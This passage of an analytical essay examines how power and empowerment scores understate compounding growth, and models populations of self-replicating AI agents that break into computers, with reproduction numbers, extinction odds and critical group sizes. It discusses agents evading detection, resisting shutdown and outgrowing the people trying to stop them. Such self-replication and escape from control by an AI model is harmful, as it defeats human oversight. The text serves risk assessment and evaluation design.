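With growth, the long-horizon terms are the ones that differ. In the earlier example of A and B, suppose the number of reachable states equals the stock and the episode has no length limit. Multiplying the sum by 1−λ makes the weights add up to one, so A scores 6.64 bits for any λ. B scores the weighted average of 1, 2, 3, … bits, which is exactly 1/(1−λ). This is 5 bits at λ = 0.8, which is less than A's score, and 20 bits at λ = 0.95, which is far more. The order changes at about λ = 0.85. If the episode lasts only six months, B scores lower than A in every term of the sum, so A is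 ahead for any λ.

The discounted sum solves the odd-and-even problem. For the hallway, the weighted average is 1/(1+λ) bits, which approaches half a bit as λ approaches 1.

In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) try to derive the horizon from the system itself. They study linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, with random disturbances and limited control energy. The score is the channel capacity between all the controller's actions over a period T and the sensor reading at the end of that period.

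In simulations of three damped systems, which settle down again after a push, empowerment peaked at a certain time horizon T. The systems had time constants (roughly how long each takes to respond) of 3, 1.3 and 0.6 seconds, and the peak came at a shorter T for systems with shorter time constants. The effect of a control signal on a damped system fades over time, so signals from long ago make no detectable difference to the final state. The peak therefore gives a horizon without anyone having to choose one.

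A growing stock doesn't settle down, so it resembles the unstable systems they also analyse, in which any deviation grows exponentially. They show that with a perfect sensor, the capacity of such a system still approaches a finite limit as T goes to infinity, because the random disturbances grow along with the effects of control. Suppose a controller can shift a quantity by 10 units in either direction while chance shifts it by about one. After everything has grown a thousandfold, the controller's effect is 10,000 units and the effect of chance is about 1,000, so an observer can distinguish no more results than before.

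So growth can disappear from the score entirely, whereas the logarithm only compressed it. The score is a reasonable measure of how precisely the agent controls its future, but a danger threshold depends on the size of the stock. An agent that will end up with somewhere between one and ten million copies of itself, depending on luck, is dangerous even if it can't control the exact number. The fixed energy budget also fits poorly, because an agent that reinvests has more to act with every month.

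The argument for a short horizon also does not apply to growth. The controller's latest actions matter most to the final state of a damped system, but in an unstable system the earliest actions matter most because their effects have had the longest time to grow.

### Measures of human power

Some recent work uses measures of this kind for people instead of machines. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should aim to preserve and increase the power of the humans around them. Their metric brings back goals. For each goal g that a person might have, the AI system estimates V(g), the chance that the person would reach it if they tried. The person's power is

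W = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of V(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is set above 1 to favour reliable results. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain results is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, is worth 0 bits. Someone who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so exponential growth in the number of goals appears as a straight line here too.

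This metric uses two discount factors. The first, γ_h, applies to the human's rewards and lowers V for goals that take longer to reach. The second, γ_r, applies when the AI system adds up human power over all future moments, and it gives later moments less weight. Heitzig and Potham sum over time because they want the system's objective to include people's later power as well as their present power, and they use a discounted sum because it is tractable.

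They also want to limit how much power the system can take from people at one time to give them more at another, so they transform W to make each additional bit count for less than the one before. With one human and one permitted choice of parameters, the system receives −4^(−W) at each moment. A person who always has 1 bit contributes −0.25 per moment, while one who alternates between 0 and 2 bits contributes −0.53 on average.

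This is sensible for protecting people, since losing the last bit of power is much worse than not gaining a twentieth. But the transformed score is unsuitable for measuring how dangerous an AI agent is, because it rises by less than a millionth when the agent goes from a thousand attainable goals to a million.

Heitzig and Potham returned to the subject in August 2026 with *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. According to Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, the August paper derives its measure from axioms and uses the simplest form they allow, which is discounting with a γ_h between 0 and 1. A goal that the person is certain to reach after τ steps counts as γ_h^τ, and a goal that the person might never reach counts for less. The power formula then raises this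 number to the exponent ζ, which increases the effect of delay. With γ_h = 0.9 and ζ = 2, a goal ten steps away has 12% of the weight of a goal already reached, instead of the 35% that γ_h alone would give.

Suppose agent A can reach any of 100 goals within a month. Agent B has one goal that it has already reached, and the number it can reach doubles every month. Each month, B gains twice as many new goals as the month before, but under the formula the additional delay multiplies the weight of each by γ_h². B scores higher than A if the model covers at least seven months of growth with γ_h = 0.99, or at least nine months with γ_h = 0.9. With γ_h = 0.7, the weights shrink slightly faster than the number of new goals grows, and B stays behind A however long it keeps doubling. The August model allows only finitely many steps, so whoever builds it has to choose a length as well as a discount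 factor.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues divide the interaction between a person and an AI system into windows of T steps and assume that the person has one goal per window. A finite window keeps the calculation well defined without discounting, so they allow γ_h = 1 and use it in their worked examples. A goal reached in the first step then counts as much as one reached in the last, and a goal that takes T+1 steps doesn't count at all. B is therefore behind A in a six-month window and ahead in a seven-month one.

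If γ_h is below 1, the value a person gets for a goal depends on the kind of goal as well as on how fast they can achieve it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discount each goal by the time until its success is first guaranteed. For a goal like "never enter the room", this happens only at the end of the window. With γ_h = 0.99 and a window of 100 steps, a person who is certain to stay out of the room gets a value of 0.37 for this goal, while someone who can eat an apple in the next step gets 0.99 for the goal of eating it.

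They also compare this kind of power with a version of empowerment that fixes some of the problems described above by letting the agent react to what it observes and by counting whole histories instead of final states. The agent with ten steps and a thousand actions at each step now scores 99.7 bits in any window of ten steps or more, because it can produce 10^30 different histories, which now still count as different after it shuts down. They give the score in bits per window rather than per step so they can compare it with the number of bits needed to identify the person's goal.

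But counting histories rewards activity that achieves nothing. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and a window of three steps. One AI assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches that don't affect them. Another freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. The person has 9 bits of empowerment with the first assistant and 3.7 with the second. A longer window widens this gap, because empowerment grows in proportion to the window's length with the first assistant but only with its logarithm with the second. At 30 steps, the scores are 90 bits and 6.9.

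## Why a score taken today misses compounding growth

POWER and empowerment can count growth only if it pays off within the evaluation horizon, which may have to be longer than the growth period. Suppose agent A can choose among three options, meaning states it can stay in forever. Agent B must first build for 100 steps. It starts with the prospect of one option and doubles that number every 10 steps, so it ends with 2^10 = 1,024.

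Rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Because A moves straight to the best of its three options and stays there, each of its future rewards averages 0.75, so its POWER is 0.75 at any γ.

B has no choice while it builds, so each of its first 100 rewards averages 1/2. Those steps have a total weight of 1−γ^100. From step 101 onwards B sits in the best of its 1,024 options, which averages 1024/1025, and these later steps have the remaining weight, γ^100. B's score is therefore

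POWER = (1−γ^100) × 1/2 + γ^100 × 1024/1025 = 1/2 + γ^100 × (1024/1025 − 1/2)

| γ | Effective horizon | γ^100 | B's score | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.00003 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.9931 | 145 steps | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The ranking flips where B's score equals A's score of 0.75. This happens when γ^100 = 0.25/0.499, or about 0.501, so γ is about 0.993. An assessor whose effective horizon exactly matches B's building time still ranks B below A. At γ = 0.9, B gets the same score, to two decimals, as an agent that has already been shut down.

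Part of this comes from requiring B to finish all its doublings. If B could stop after any doubling and keep the options it had, it could stop after 40 steps with 16 options. At γ = 0.99 that plan alone scores 0.80, above A's 0.75, and the γ at which the ranking flips would be about 0.985 or lower. A modeller who assumes that an agent gets nothing from a long project until it finishes may be understating the agent's power.

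### Delay and the ceiling

Delay holds B's score down, and so does a ceiling on POWER. The two need different remedies.

Delay reduces the weight on later rewards by the factor γ^T, where T is the number of steps before the options open. Even if B ended up with unlimited options, so that its rewards after building averaged 1, its score at γ = 0.99 would rise only from 0.6827 to 0.6830. More growth can't close the gap with A at this γ, because 63% of the weight falls on the building steps. B can pass 0.75 only if more than half of the weight falls after building, so at γ = 0.99 building can take at most 68 steps. The only remedies are to use a larger γ or start measuring later.

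The ceiling would apply even if B had all its options today. Turner and colleagues prove (Proposition 5.4) that POWER can't exceed the highest reward any state offers, averaged over the pool of goals. An agent reaches this ceiling if it can get to every state in one step, with certainty, and stay there. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ceiling is at most 1, and with uniform rewards the score approaches 1 quickly as the number of options grows. A thousand options give a score of 0.9990 and a million give 0.999999. Giving A a fourth option would raise its score by 0.05, about fifty times as much as B would gain by going from a thousand options to a million.

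Each doubling therefore adds less to the score than the one before. Going from one option to two adds 0.167, while going from 512 to 1,024 adds 0.001. Every doubling still delays B by another ten steps, so B does better at γ = 0.99 by stopping early.

With uniform rewards and no delay, the score for n options is n/(n+1), so an assessor can undo this compression by dividing the score by one minus itself, which gives n. With any delay, this calculation gives the wrong number of options. For B at γ = 0.99, it gives about two instead of 1,024.

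A different pool of goals removes the compression. Some of Turner and colleagues' examples use reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to all others. Suppose the pool contains one such goal for each of M states, all equally likely. An agent that can choose immediately among n of those states scores n/M, so an agent with a million options scores a thousand times as high as one with a thousand. The maximum score is still 1, but only an agent that can reach all M states gets it.

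The single-target pool also changes the comparison between A and B. A scores 3/M. B passes through each building state once and then has its 1,024 options, so it scores (1 + 1023γ^100)/M. B now scores higher than A for any γ above about 0.94, which is an effective horizon of 17 steps instead of 145. At γ = 0.99, it scores 125 times as much as A. Three options are enough to nearly satisfy most goals in the uniform pool, whereas each goal in the single-target pool requires the agent to reach one particular outcome. The single-target pool seems closer to an assessor's concern, which is whether the agent could reach some specific harmful outcome.

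### Scoring again later

A short horizon would be less of a problem if the assessor repeated her measurement. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) shows how values at a low discount factor γ, such as programmers often use in training, relate to values at a higher one, γ′. For an agent that follows a fixed policy, today's value at γ′ equals today's value at γ plus (γ′−γ) times a discounted sum of the values at γ in all the states the agent visits later.

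After normalisation, the first term has a weight of (1−γ′)/(1−γ), which is 1% for γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.999. So B's short-horizon score today gets 1% of the weight in its long-horizon score, and the other 99% is spread over the short-horizon scores that B would get at each later step. If an agent's position isn't changing, these scores are all alike and today's score is a good stand-in for the long-horizon one. But B's later scores are much higher than its first, so today's score understates its long-horizon score.

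An assessor could in principle collect the missing scores by measuring B again as it builds. At γ = 0.9, though, B's score stays below A's until step 94, when only six steps of building remain, and she would see almost nothing before then. If she needs more than six steps to respond, repeated short-horizon scores cannot replace a longer horizon.

### Time to the danger threshold

When an assessor knows both the stock and how fast it grows, she can skip the score and calculate a date. Call the danger threshold the level of resources or copies above which the agent could do serious harm or could no longer be stopped. A stock with a steady doubling time reaches it after

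time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / stock)

Ten copies must double about 16.6 times (log₂ 100,000) to become a million. This takes 498 days if they double every 30 days, and 116 days if they double every seven.

After a 30-day test, the slower case has 20 copies and the faster case has about 195. Neither number is close to a million, so a report that gave only the final count would describe both agents as far below the threshold.

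Errors in the threshold or the starting number of copies change the estimated date relatively little. If the true threshold is ten million instead of one million, the slower agent needs another 100 days. Starting with one copy instead of ten also adds 100 days. An assessor who has only a rough idea of how many copies would be dangerous can therefore still get a useful date. Errors in the doubling time are more serious because they multiply the whole result. Suppose the underlying trend would have given 20 copies at the end of the month. If she counts 18, she would estimate a doubling time of 35 days and a date 588 days away. If she counts 22, she would estimate a doubling time of 26 days and a date 438 days away.

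The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that no copies are lost for good. The second assumption matters most when there are few copies.

### Scores in proportion to resources

POWER has a ceiling, but an assessor could use a measure without one and simply count resources, with a thousand computers worth a thousand times as much as one. Suppose the stock multiplies by a growth factor G at each step. Its size t steps ahead is G^t times today's stock, and the discount weight is γ^t, so the discounted sum is today's stock times

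1 + γG + (γG)² + (γG)³ + …

This sum equals 1/(1−γG) if γG is below 1. If γG is 1 or more, the terms never get smaller, so the sum grows without limit.

With a doubling time of 30 days, G is 2^(1/30), or about 1.0234 per day. The critical γ is 1/G, about 0.977, which gives an effective horizon of between 43 and 44 days. The next table multiplies the sum by 1−γ, so a constant stock scores its own size.

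| Effective horizon | Score of a stock that doubles every 30 days |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.3 times today's stock |
| 30 days | 3.1 times |
| 40 days | 11 times |
| 43 days | 55 times |
| 44 days or more | no limit |

Below the critical horizon, a growing agent scores only somewhat higher than a static one of the same size, and a static agent with four times the stock still outranks it at 30 days. Near the critical horizon, extending the horizon by three or four days changes the score enormously. Beyond it, the score is useless for comparisons because a growing agent scores infinity whether it starts with one computer or a million, and whether it doubles every month or every week.

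Economists face the same difficulty. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy where machines learn to do more tasks as data accumulate. It notes that because runaway growth is possible, optimal household saving must be defined with extra care.

Real growth eventually stops, so the modeller can cap the stock. This makes the sum finite, but the score then depends heavily on a maximum that nobody knows. For example, an agent might start with ten copies that double every 30 days, with γ = 0.99 per day. Its score is about 12,000 if growth stops at a million copies and about 159,000 if it stops at a hundred million, even though the agent behaves identically in both cases for the first 498 days. Looking ahead a fixed number of days avoids both an infinite score and the need to guess the maximum, as long as the agent would still be growing at the end of that period.

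### Copying, reinvestment and slow accumulation

A software agent can grow by copying itself to more machines. Each copy can make further copies, so their number multiplies as long as there are machines to run on. Of the ways to grow considered here, this is the easiest to notice in a test because testers can count the individual copies.

In the simplest economic model of reinvestment, output is proportional to capital, and the owner saves a fixed fraction of output. The growth rate is then the return on capital times the fraction saved, minus the rate at which capital wears out. An agent that earns 10% a month and reinvests everything doubles its capital in a little over seven months. If it reinvests half, doubling takes about 14 months. The assessor wants to know what the agent could do, so she should use the highest fraction it could save rather than the fraction she observed.

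An agent that reinvests all its income has nothing left to spend, so during a test it may look less active than an agent that buys things with its income, even though it is growing faster.

The rate of return can change over time. *Data-Driven Automation* considers an economy that accumulates both capital and data as it runs. Either one alone produces only finite growth, but the two are strong complements, and together they produce growth without limit. If an agent gets better at earning as it earns more, a doubling time measured in its first month will overstate the doubling time in its tenth.

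An agent may accumulate savings, contacts or useful logins a few at a time. If this stock compounds at 0.1% a day, it grows about 38-fold in ten years. If it instead grows each day by a fixed 0.1% of its original size, it is less than five times its original size after ten years. After 30 days, however, the compounding stock is up 3.04% and the other is up 3.00%, and increases that small would be lost in the noise of most tests. A month-long test therefore can't distinguish the two by measurement, so the assessor has to find out how the agent gets its resources and whether having more of them helps it get more.

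| Growth path | After 30 days | After one year | Time to grow a thousandfold | Critical effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, doubling every 30 days | 2 times | 4,600 times | 299 days | 44 days |
| Full reinvestment at 10% a month | 1.10 times | 3.2 times | 6 years | 315 days |
| Slow accumulation at 0.1% a day | 1.03 times | 1.4 times | 19 years | 1,001 days |

The last column gives the critical horizon, at which a proportional score becomes infinite. An effective horizon of 100 days is too long for the copying agent, whose proportional score is infinite, and much too short for the slow accumulator, which scores only 11% more than an agent that doesn't grow at all.

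### Shares of a growing whole

Some kinds of danger depend on how an agent compares with everyone else. An agent may need a certain number of copies of itself to break into a bank, but to resist the people who want to stop it, it may need more computing power than they have. The second threshold is a share, so the amount of computing power the agent needs rises as the rest of the world grows.

An agent's share after one step equals its old share times its own growth factor, divided by the total's growth factor. If the slow accumulator, which grows by 44% a year, starts with a millionth of the world's computing power and everyone else's computing power grows by 3% a year, it reaches a share of 1% after 27 or 28 years. If everyone else's also grows by 44%, its share never changes. If everyone else's grows by 50%, its share falls by about a third over ten years, even though its computing power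 grows 38-fold.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this to national economies. An economy eight times the size of another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same exponential rate, but the ratio changes if growth speeds up with size. In the essay's model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has size Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) at time t, where k is a constant, so its growth rate is proportional to its size. If one economy starts at size Y and another at 2Y, the larger one's output goes to infinity at time 1/(2Yk), when the smaller one has only doubled. The model stops being believable at that point, but the lead becomes very large before then. Halfway to that time, the ratio has already risen from two to three.

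The essay then gives two reasons this might not happen. First, countries that trade grow as a bloc, and a country with 25% of world output would fall behind a bloc made up of everyone else. Second, followers can copy technology that the leader had to invent. Forethought finds the second reason fairly convincing and tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The same probably applies to a single AI agent. If it grows because it has found a better way to earn money, and others can watch what it does, they will grow faster too and its share may stop rising.

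### Patience and long-run ownership

For about a century, economists have studied who ends up with the wealth when some people save more than others. Turner and colleagues mention one branch of this work, turnpike theory, as related to their own because it studies which paths of accumulation tend to be optimal.

In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) confirmed this for an economy that has settled into a constant state, where the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

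Suppose one household discounts the future at 3% a year and another at 4%. Roughly, a household builds up capital when the return is above its discount rate and runs it down when the return is below. If capital returns 5%, both households save. But the return falls as capital becomes more plentiful, and once it drops below 4%, the second household starts selling while the first keeps buying. The economy stops changing when the return reaches 3%, and by then the second household has sold all its capital.

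Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove a stronger result for a continuous-time version of the model. Whatever the starting distribution, the most patient household owns all the capital from some date onward. That household may even start with no capital, since it can save out of its wages, and a measure of present wealth would then give it a score of zero.

Their theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. Like POWER at γ = 1, it describes only what happens eventually, which is of little use to an assessor responsible for the next five years. The result is also fragile, because when time moves in discrete steps, as in Becker's model, the economy can cycle or behave chaotically. In one known example, even the most patient household keeps returning to zero capital.

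The households in this model live forever, foresee all future prices, never change their discount rates and can't borrow. Each is also too small to affect prices. The assumption that households live forever doesn't fit an AI agent that someone might shut down, and the assumption that each is too small to affect prices would hardly fit an agent that came to own most of the capital.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, survey related work, including their own 1992 result. They describe each trader by a savings rate and a rule for dividing the savings among assets, each of which pays out in only one possible state of the world. If one trader's share of total wealth has a higher expected growth rate, measured in logarithms, than every other trader's, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader who saves at least as much as anyone else and divides the savings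 according to the true probabilities of the states has the highest possible expected growth rate.

Saving can also make up for bad judgement. Suppose an event happens with probability 0.6 each period. One trader knows this and saves 95% of her wealth, while another thinks the probability is 0.5 and saves 98%. In Blume and Easley's formula, the score for long-run survival is the logarithm of the savings rate minus a penalty for wrong beliefs. The first trader scores −0.051 and the second scores −0.020 − 0.020 = −0.040, so the second ends up with all the wealth. If he starts with a thousandth of her wealth, he needs about 630 periods on average to catch up. In a 30-period test, bad luck would make him fall further behind about 43% of the time.

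Blume and Easley also warn that high expected returns don't guarantee survival. Suppose an agent can bet at even odds on something that happens 60% of the time. If it stakes everything on each bet, its average stock grows by 20% per bet. After ten bets, however, it has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times its original stock and a 99.4% chance of holding nothing. A score proportional to resources uses the average, so G is 1.2 and the score is infinite at any effective horizon of six bets or more. If the agent instead stakes a fifth of its stock each time, which maximises the expected logarithm of the stock, it typically doubles its stock about every 34 bets. An assessor who uses average growth would be far more worried about the reckless agent, although the cautious one is much more likely to survive. She may have reason to worry about the 0.6% chance too, but she should know that it is what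 her score measures.

These results also assume that the economy is bounded and that traders can bet on every possible event. If total income keeps growing, survival also depends on how quickly each trader's appetite for more consumption fades as he gets richer. With fast enough growth, a trader whose appetite fades slowly can displace one who would otherwise have won. Blume and Easley give an example where traders can't bet on every event, and an overoptimistic trader drives out one with correct beliefs. The optimist saves more because he expects a return of three where the true return is two. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from one half at the first date to 2.5% at the tenth.

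In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) apply this kind of argument to an economy where machines do all the work. They expect the heirs of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up with nearly everything. Following the economist Thomas Piketty, they point out that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones, since the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. A growth rate measured while a fortune is small would therefore be too low once the fortune is large.

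Their forecast depends on machines being able to replace labour easily. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to the essay, explains that in the past they mostly couldn't. Each extra machine needed people to work with it, so returns fell as capital accumulated, and the process corrected itself. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi objects to other assumptions, some of them unstated: that governments respect private property indefinitely and at any scale, that they don't redistribute much of it, and that people stay in control of their own decisions when machines can outthink them. An assessor can't take any of these for granted. The agent she is assessing may legally own nothing, in which case its operators can confiscate whatever it has earned. It may also take resources without paying for them, which would make its savings rate a poor guide to how fast it will grow.

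## Self-replication: when a small population grows and when it dies out

The doubling formula in the previous section assumes that no copies disappear for good. Real copies would disappear when an owner wiped the machine, a stolen password stopped working or the money to rent machines ran out. A population of copies grows only if it sets up new copies faster than existing ones disappear.

Suppose each copy sets up new copies at a rate of b per day and has a hazard rate of d per day. A population of N copies then changes by (b − d) × N per day on average, so it tends to grow if b is greater than d and shrink if b is less than d. A larger N makes the change bigger but doesn't affect its direction.

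Epidemiologists describe this balance with a reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects. For AI copies, it is the average number of new copies that one copy sets up before it is lost. A copy lasts 1/d days on average and sets up b new copies per day, so the reproduction number is b/d. The population grows on average if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

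Suppose copies last 30 days on average. One population has 1,000 copies and a reproduction number of 0.9, so it halves about every 208 days. Another has 10 copies and a reproduction number of 1.2, so it doubles about every 104 days. After 461 days both have about 215 copies, and from then on the second is larger.

The two groups could also be two versions of an agent in a single population. The total would then fall from 1,010 to about 407 over the first 13 months and grow after that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts this kind of selection, in which copies that are better at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference replace the others. An assessor who watched only the total would see a steady decline during those months.

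A shrinking population can also do a lot of damage before it disappears. With a reproduction number of 0.9, each starting copy leads to ten copies in total, counting itself, so 1,000 copies lead to 10,000. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, give a historical example of how far the total can exceed the peak number at any one time. Plague killed about 250 of the 350 people in the English village of Eyam in 1665 and 1666, but models suggest that no more than about 30 were infected at once. An assessor should set the danger threshold for the total if each copy of an agent can do harm alone, such as by emptying one bank account, and for the peak if the copies have to act together.

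The reproduction number counts successors per generation, so how fast a population grows also depends on how long a generation takes. If every generation takes the same time T, *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* gives the reproduction number as e^(rT), where r is the growth rate. At a reproduction number of 1.2, the population doubles in 3.8 generations, which is 3.8 days if a generation takes one day and 114 days if it takes 30. The doubling time in the example above is 104 days rather than 114 because those copies set up successors throughout their lives, not all at the same age.

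The previous section gave a critical effective horizon of about 44 days for copies that double every 30 days. If γ is the chance that a copy survives another day, that horizon is also the average time copies must last to keep their number constant.

### Extinction by chance

A population with a reproduction number above 1 can still die out through bad luck while it is small. Suppose copies set up new ones 1.2 times as fast as they disappear. The next thing to happen to a single copy is either that it sets up another, with probability 1.2/2.2, or that it disappears, with probability 1/2.2. Let x be the chance that its line eventually dies out, where the line includes the copy and all its descendants. If the copy disappears first, the line is gone. If it sets up another, there are two copies whose lines must both die out, which has probability x². Therefore

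x = 1/2.2 + (1.2/2.2) × x²

The solutions are 1 and 1/1.2, and the smaller is correct whenever the reproduction number is above 1. A single copy's line therefore dies out with probability 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If there are twenty copies, all twenty lines die out with probability (1/1.2)^20, or about 0.026. Thompson and colleagues give the general formula for the chance of a major epidemic, 1 − (1/R)^n, where R is the reproduction number and n is the number of initial cases.

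| Reproduction number | One copy's line dies out | Twenty copies' lines all die out | Copies needed for less than a 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | certain | certain | no number is enough |
| 1.05 | 95% | 38% | 95 |
| 1.2 | 83% | 2.6% | 26 |
| 2 | 50% | one in a million | 7 |

The average size of a population can be misleading because so much luck is involved. Suppose a population starts with a single copy, the reproduction number is 1.2, and copies last 30 days on average. After 300 days the average number of copies is 7.4. But in 81% of cases none are left, and in the remaining 19% there are about 39 on average.

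An assessor who releases one copy into a sealed test network and sees its line die out has learned little, because this would happen five times out of six even if the reproduction number were 1.2. To reject 1.2 at the usual 5% level, she would need to see 17 separate lines all die out.

The formula assumes that targets are plentiful and that each line survives or dies out independently of the others. Twenty copies that all got in through the same software flaw are not independent, because one repair could remove them all. A 10% chance of such a repair early on raises the chance of extinction from 2.6% to about 12%.

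The formula also assumes that copies differ only by luck. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* explains that, for a given reproduction number, the chance of an epidemic depends on how much individuals vary in the number of people they infect. Suppose one copy in ten gets into a data centre and sets up 12 successors, while the other nine set up none. The average is still 1.2, but a single copy's line now dies out with probability 0.97, and a population that starts with twenty copies dies out about half the time. Such a population is more likely to die out, but it grows faster if it survives. The assessor would learn even less about it from a few early failures.

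### Copies that help each other

So far, we have assumed that a copy's chance of setting up successors doesn't depend on how many other copies there are. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) drops that assumption in its model of a population of AI agents that break into computers to run more agents.

The population consists of active systems, called units. Each unit has its own model, tools, memory and computing budget, and can take part in later attempts to add units. A copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on another machine counts only once it is running and able to help. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. A population can also grow by recruiting agents that are already running, as happened in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

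In the first version of the model, every unit works alone. During each interval, its attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ units on average. A fraction μ of the existing units disappears in the same interval. The expected change per interval is

N × (κq − μ)

The reproduction number is κq/μ, so the population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. For example, if a success adds half a unit on average (κ = 0.5) and a tenth of the units disappear in each interval (μ = 0.1), q has to be above 20% for the population to grow. At q = 10%, the population shrinks by 5% per interval whether it has 16 units or 16,000. There is a capability threshold but no critical population size, so a test on a small group would correctly show whether a large one would grow.

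In the second version, all N units work on one joint attempt per interval, and its chance of success, p(N), depends on N. Success adds κN units, so the expected change in the population is N × (κp(N) − μ). The population is expected to grow if p(N) is above μ/κ, and a large enough population might exceed this threshold even though none of its members has become more capable.

To find out how p(N) increases, Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each additional level of depth multiplies the number of paths by a fixed factor, so the depth that the group can search grows only with the logarithm of its work. They assume that the group's useful work is proportional to N. They also assume that searching slightly deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved. Together, these assumptions give

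1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is the number of units tested and p_ref is their success rate. The exponent β, called the collaboration gain, measures how much additional units help. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

In the main example, 16 units succeed 10% of the time and the population needs a success rate of 20% to grow, so the failure rate has to fall from 90% to 80%. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the population lowers the failure rate by only about 2.4% of its current value. Reaching 80% therefore takes nearly five doublings, which gives a critical population of about 463.

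| Units | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.78 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 |

Agents that would look safe in a laboratory test of 16, with a reproduction number of 0.5, could still grow in number if the laboratory deployed 1,000 of them. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

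This is also a problem for power scores. A modeller who fits the transition rule to a group of 16 agents will find a decline at every step. If she applies that rate of decline to 1,000 agents, the score will show them dying out too, however long the time horizon.

The estimate of 463 is very sensitive to measurement error. If the 16 agents had succeeded in ten out of 100 attempts, their true success rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 17%. With everything else unchanged, the critical population would be about 1,600 at the low rate and 46 at the high one.

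The value of β matters just as much. In an appendix, Crawley and Tanaka fit it to results that OpenAI published for groups of one, four and 16 agents running its GPT-5.6 Sol model. On a benchmark where agents write working exploits for known software flaws, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning effort the model used. With the other numbers from the main example, the critical population would be about 1,800 at the low end of this range and 88 at the high end. On a benchmark of difficult web searches, β ranged from 0.113 to 0.328, which would put the critical population between 23 and 45. Neither benchmark tests whether agents can set up more agents, and many other curves would fit three data points. Crawley and Tanaka therefore treat the fits only as a check that the data are consistent with their model.

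The researchers call their work a toy theory and don't claim that any existing population is close to a critical size. Their main practical point is that agents can be used in much larger groups than those tested. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. The researchers propose "population pacing", in which a laboratory gradually increases the number of agents in controlled environments, measures how success changes and re-estimates the critical size for each new model. This seems sensible even if their formula is wrong, because the laboratory needs the formula only for sizes that nobody has tested.

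### When the assumptions fail

In the model, the same fraction of units disappears in each interval whatever the population size, but larger populations might be easier to detect. In the example with κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, a population of 10,000 gains about 14% per interval and loses 10%. If detection raises the loss rate to just over 14% by the time the population reaches that size, growth stops there. The loss rate could instead fall if a large population overwhelmed the people trying to remove it, which would lower the critical size.

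The model also assumes that computers, passwords and agents to recruit don't become scarce. In the basic model of an infection that people can catch repeatedly, which Thompson and colleagues also use, scarcity limits growth. Suppose copies can occupy 1,000 machines and can return to a machine after someone has cleaned it, and the reproduction number is 1.2 while almost all the machines are free. Once copies occupy 167 machines, a sixth of the attempts to spread reach machines that already have a copy, and additions only just equal losses. The population then stays around 167 and has practically no chance of reaching a danger threshold of 500. With an initial reproduction number of 3, it would pass the threshold and settle at about 667.

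A success also has to add units in proportion to the existing population. This assumption is reasonable if the group finds a way into a large network and every unit can then use it. But a break-in may yield a fixed amount of computing power, such as one server with room for eight units. Expected additions then never exceed eight per interval, and if 10% of units are lost each interval, the population can't keep growing beyond 80.

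Crawley and Tanaka examine what happens if a group's useful work doesn't grow in proportion to its size. If members duplicate some of each other's searches, so that useful work grows as N^0.72, the critical population rises from 463 to about 1,714. If a shared bottleneck makes useful work level off, with a scale of 1,500 units, the critical population is about 550, but no population grows if β is below about 0.026 in this example. If coordination costs eventually make a larger group do less useful work than a smaller one, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. They point out that this last case requires the congestion to be unavoidable, since the agents could otherwise leave some units idle or split into separate groups.

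The assumption about search depth may be the least certain. It implies that a large enough group will almost always succeed, but some obstacles can't be overcome by searching harder. If no machine within reach can run the model, for example, 10,000 agents will fail just as one would. If such obstacles limit the success rate to 18% and the population needs 20%, it has no critical size.

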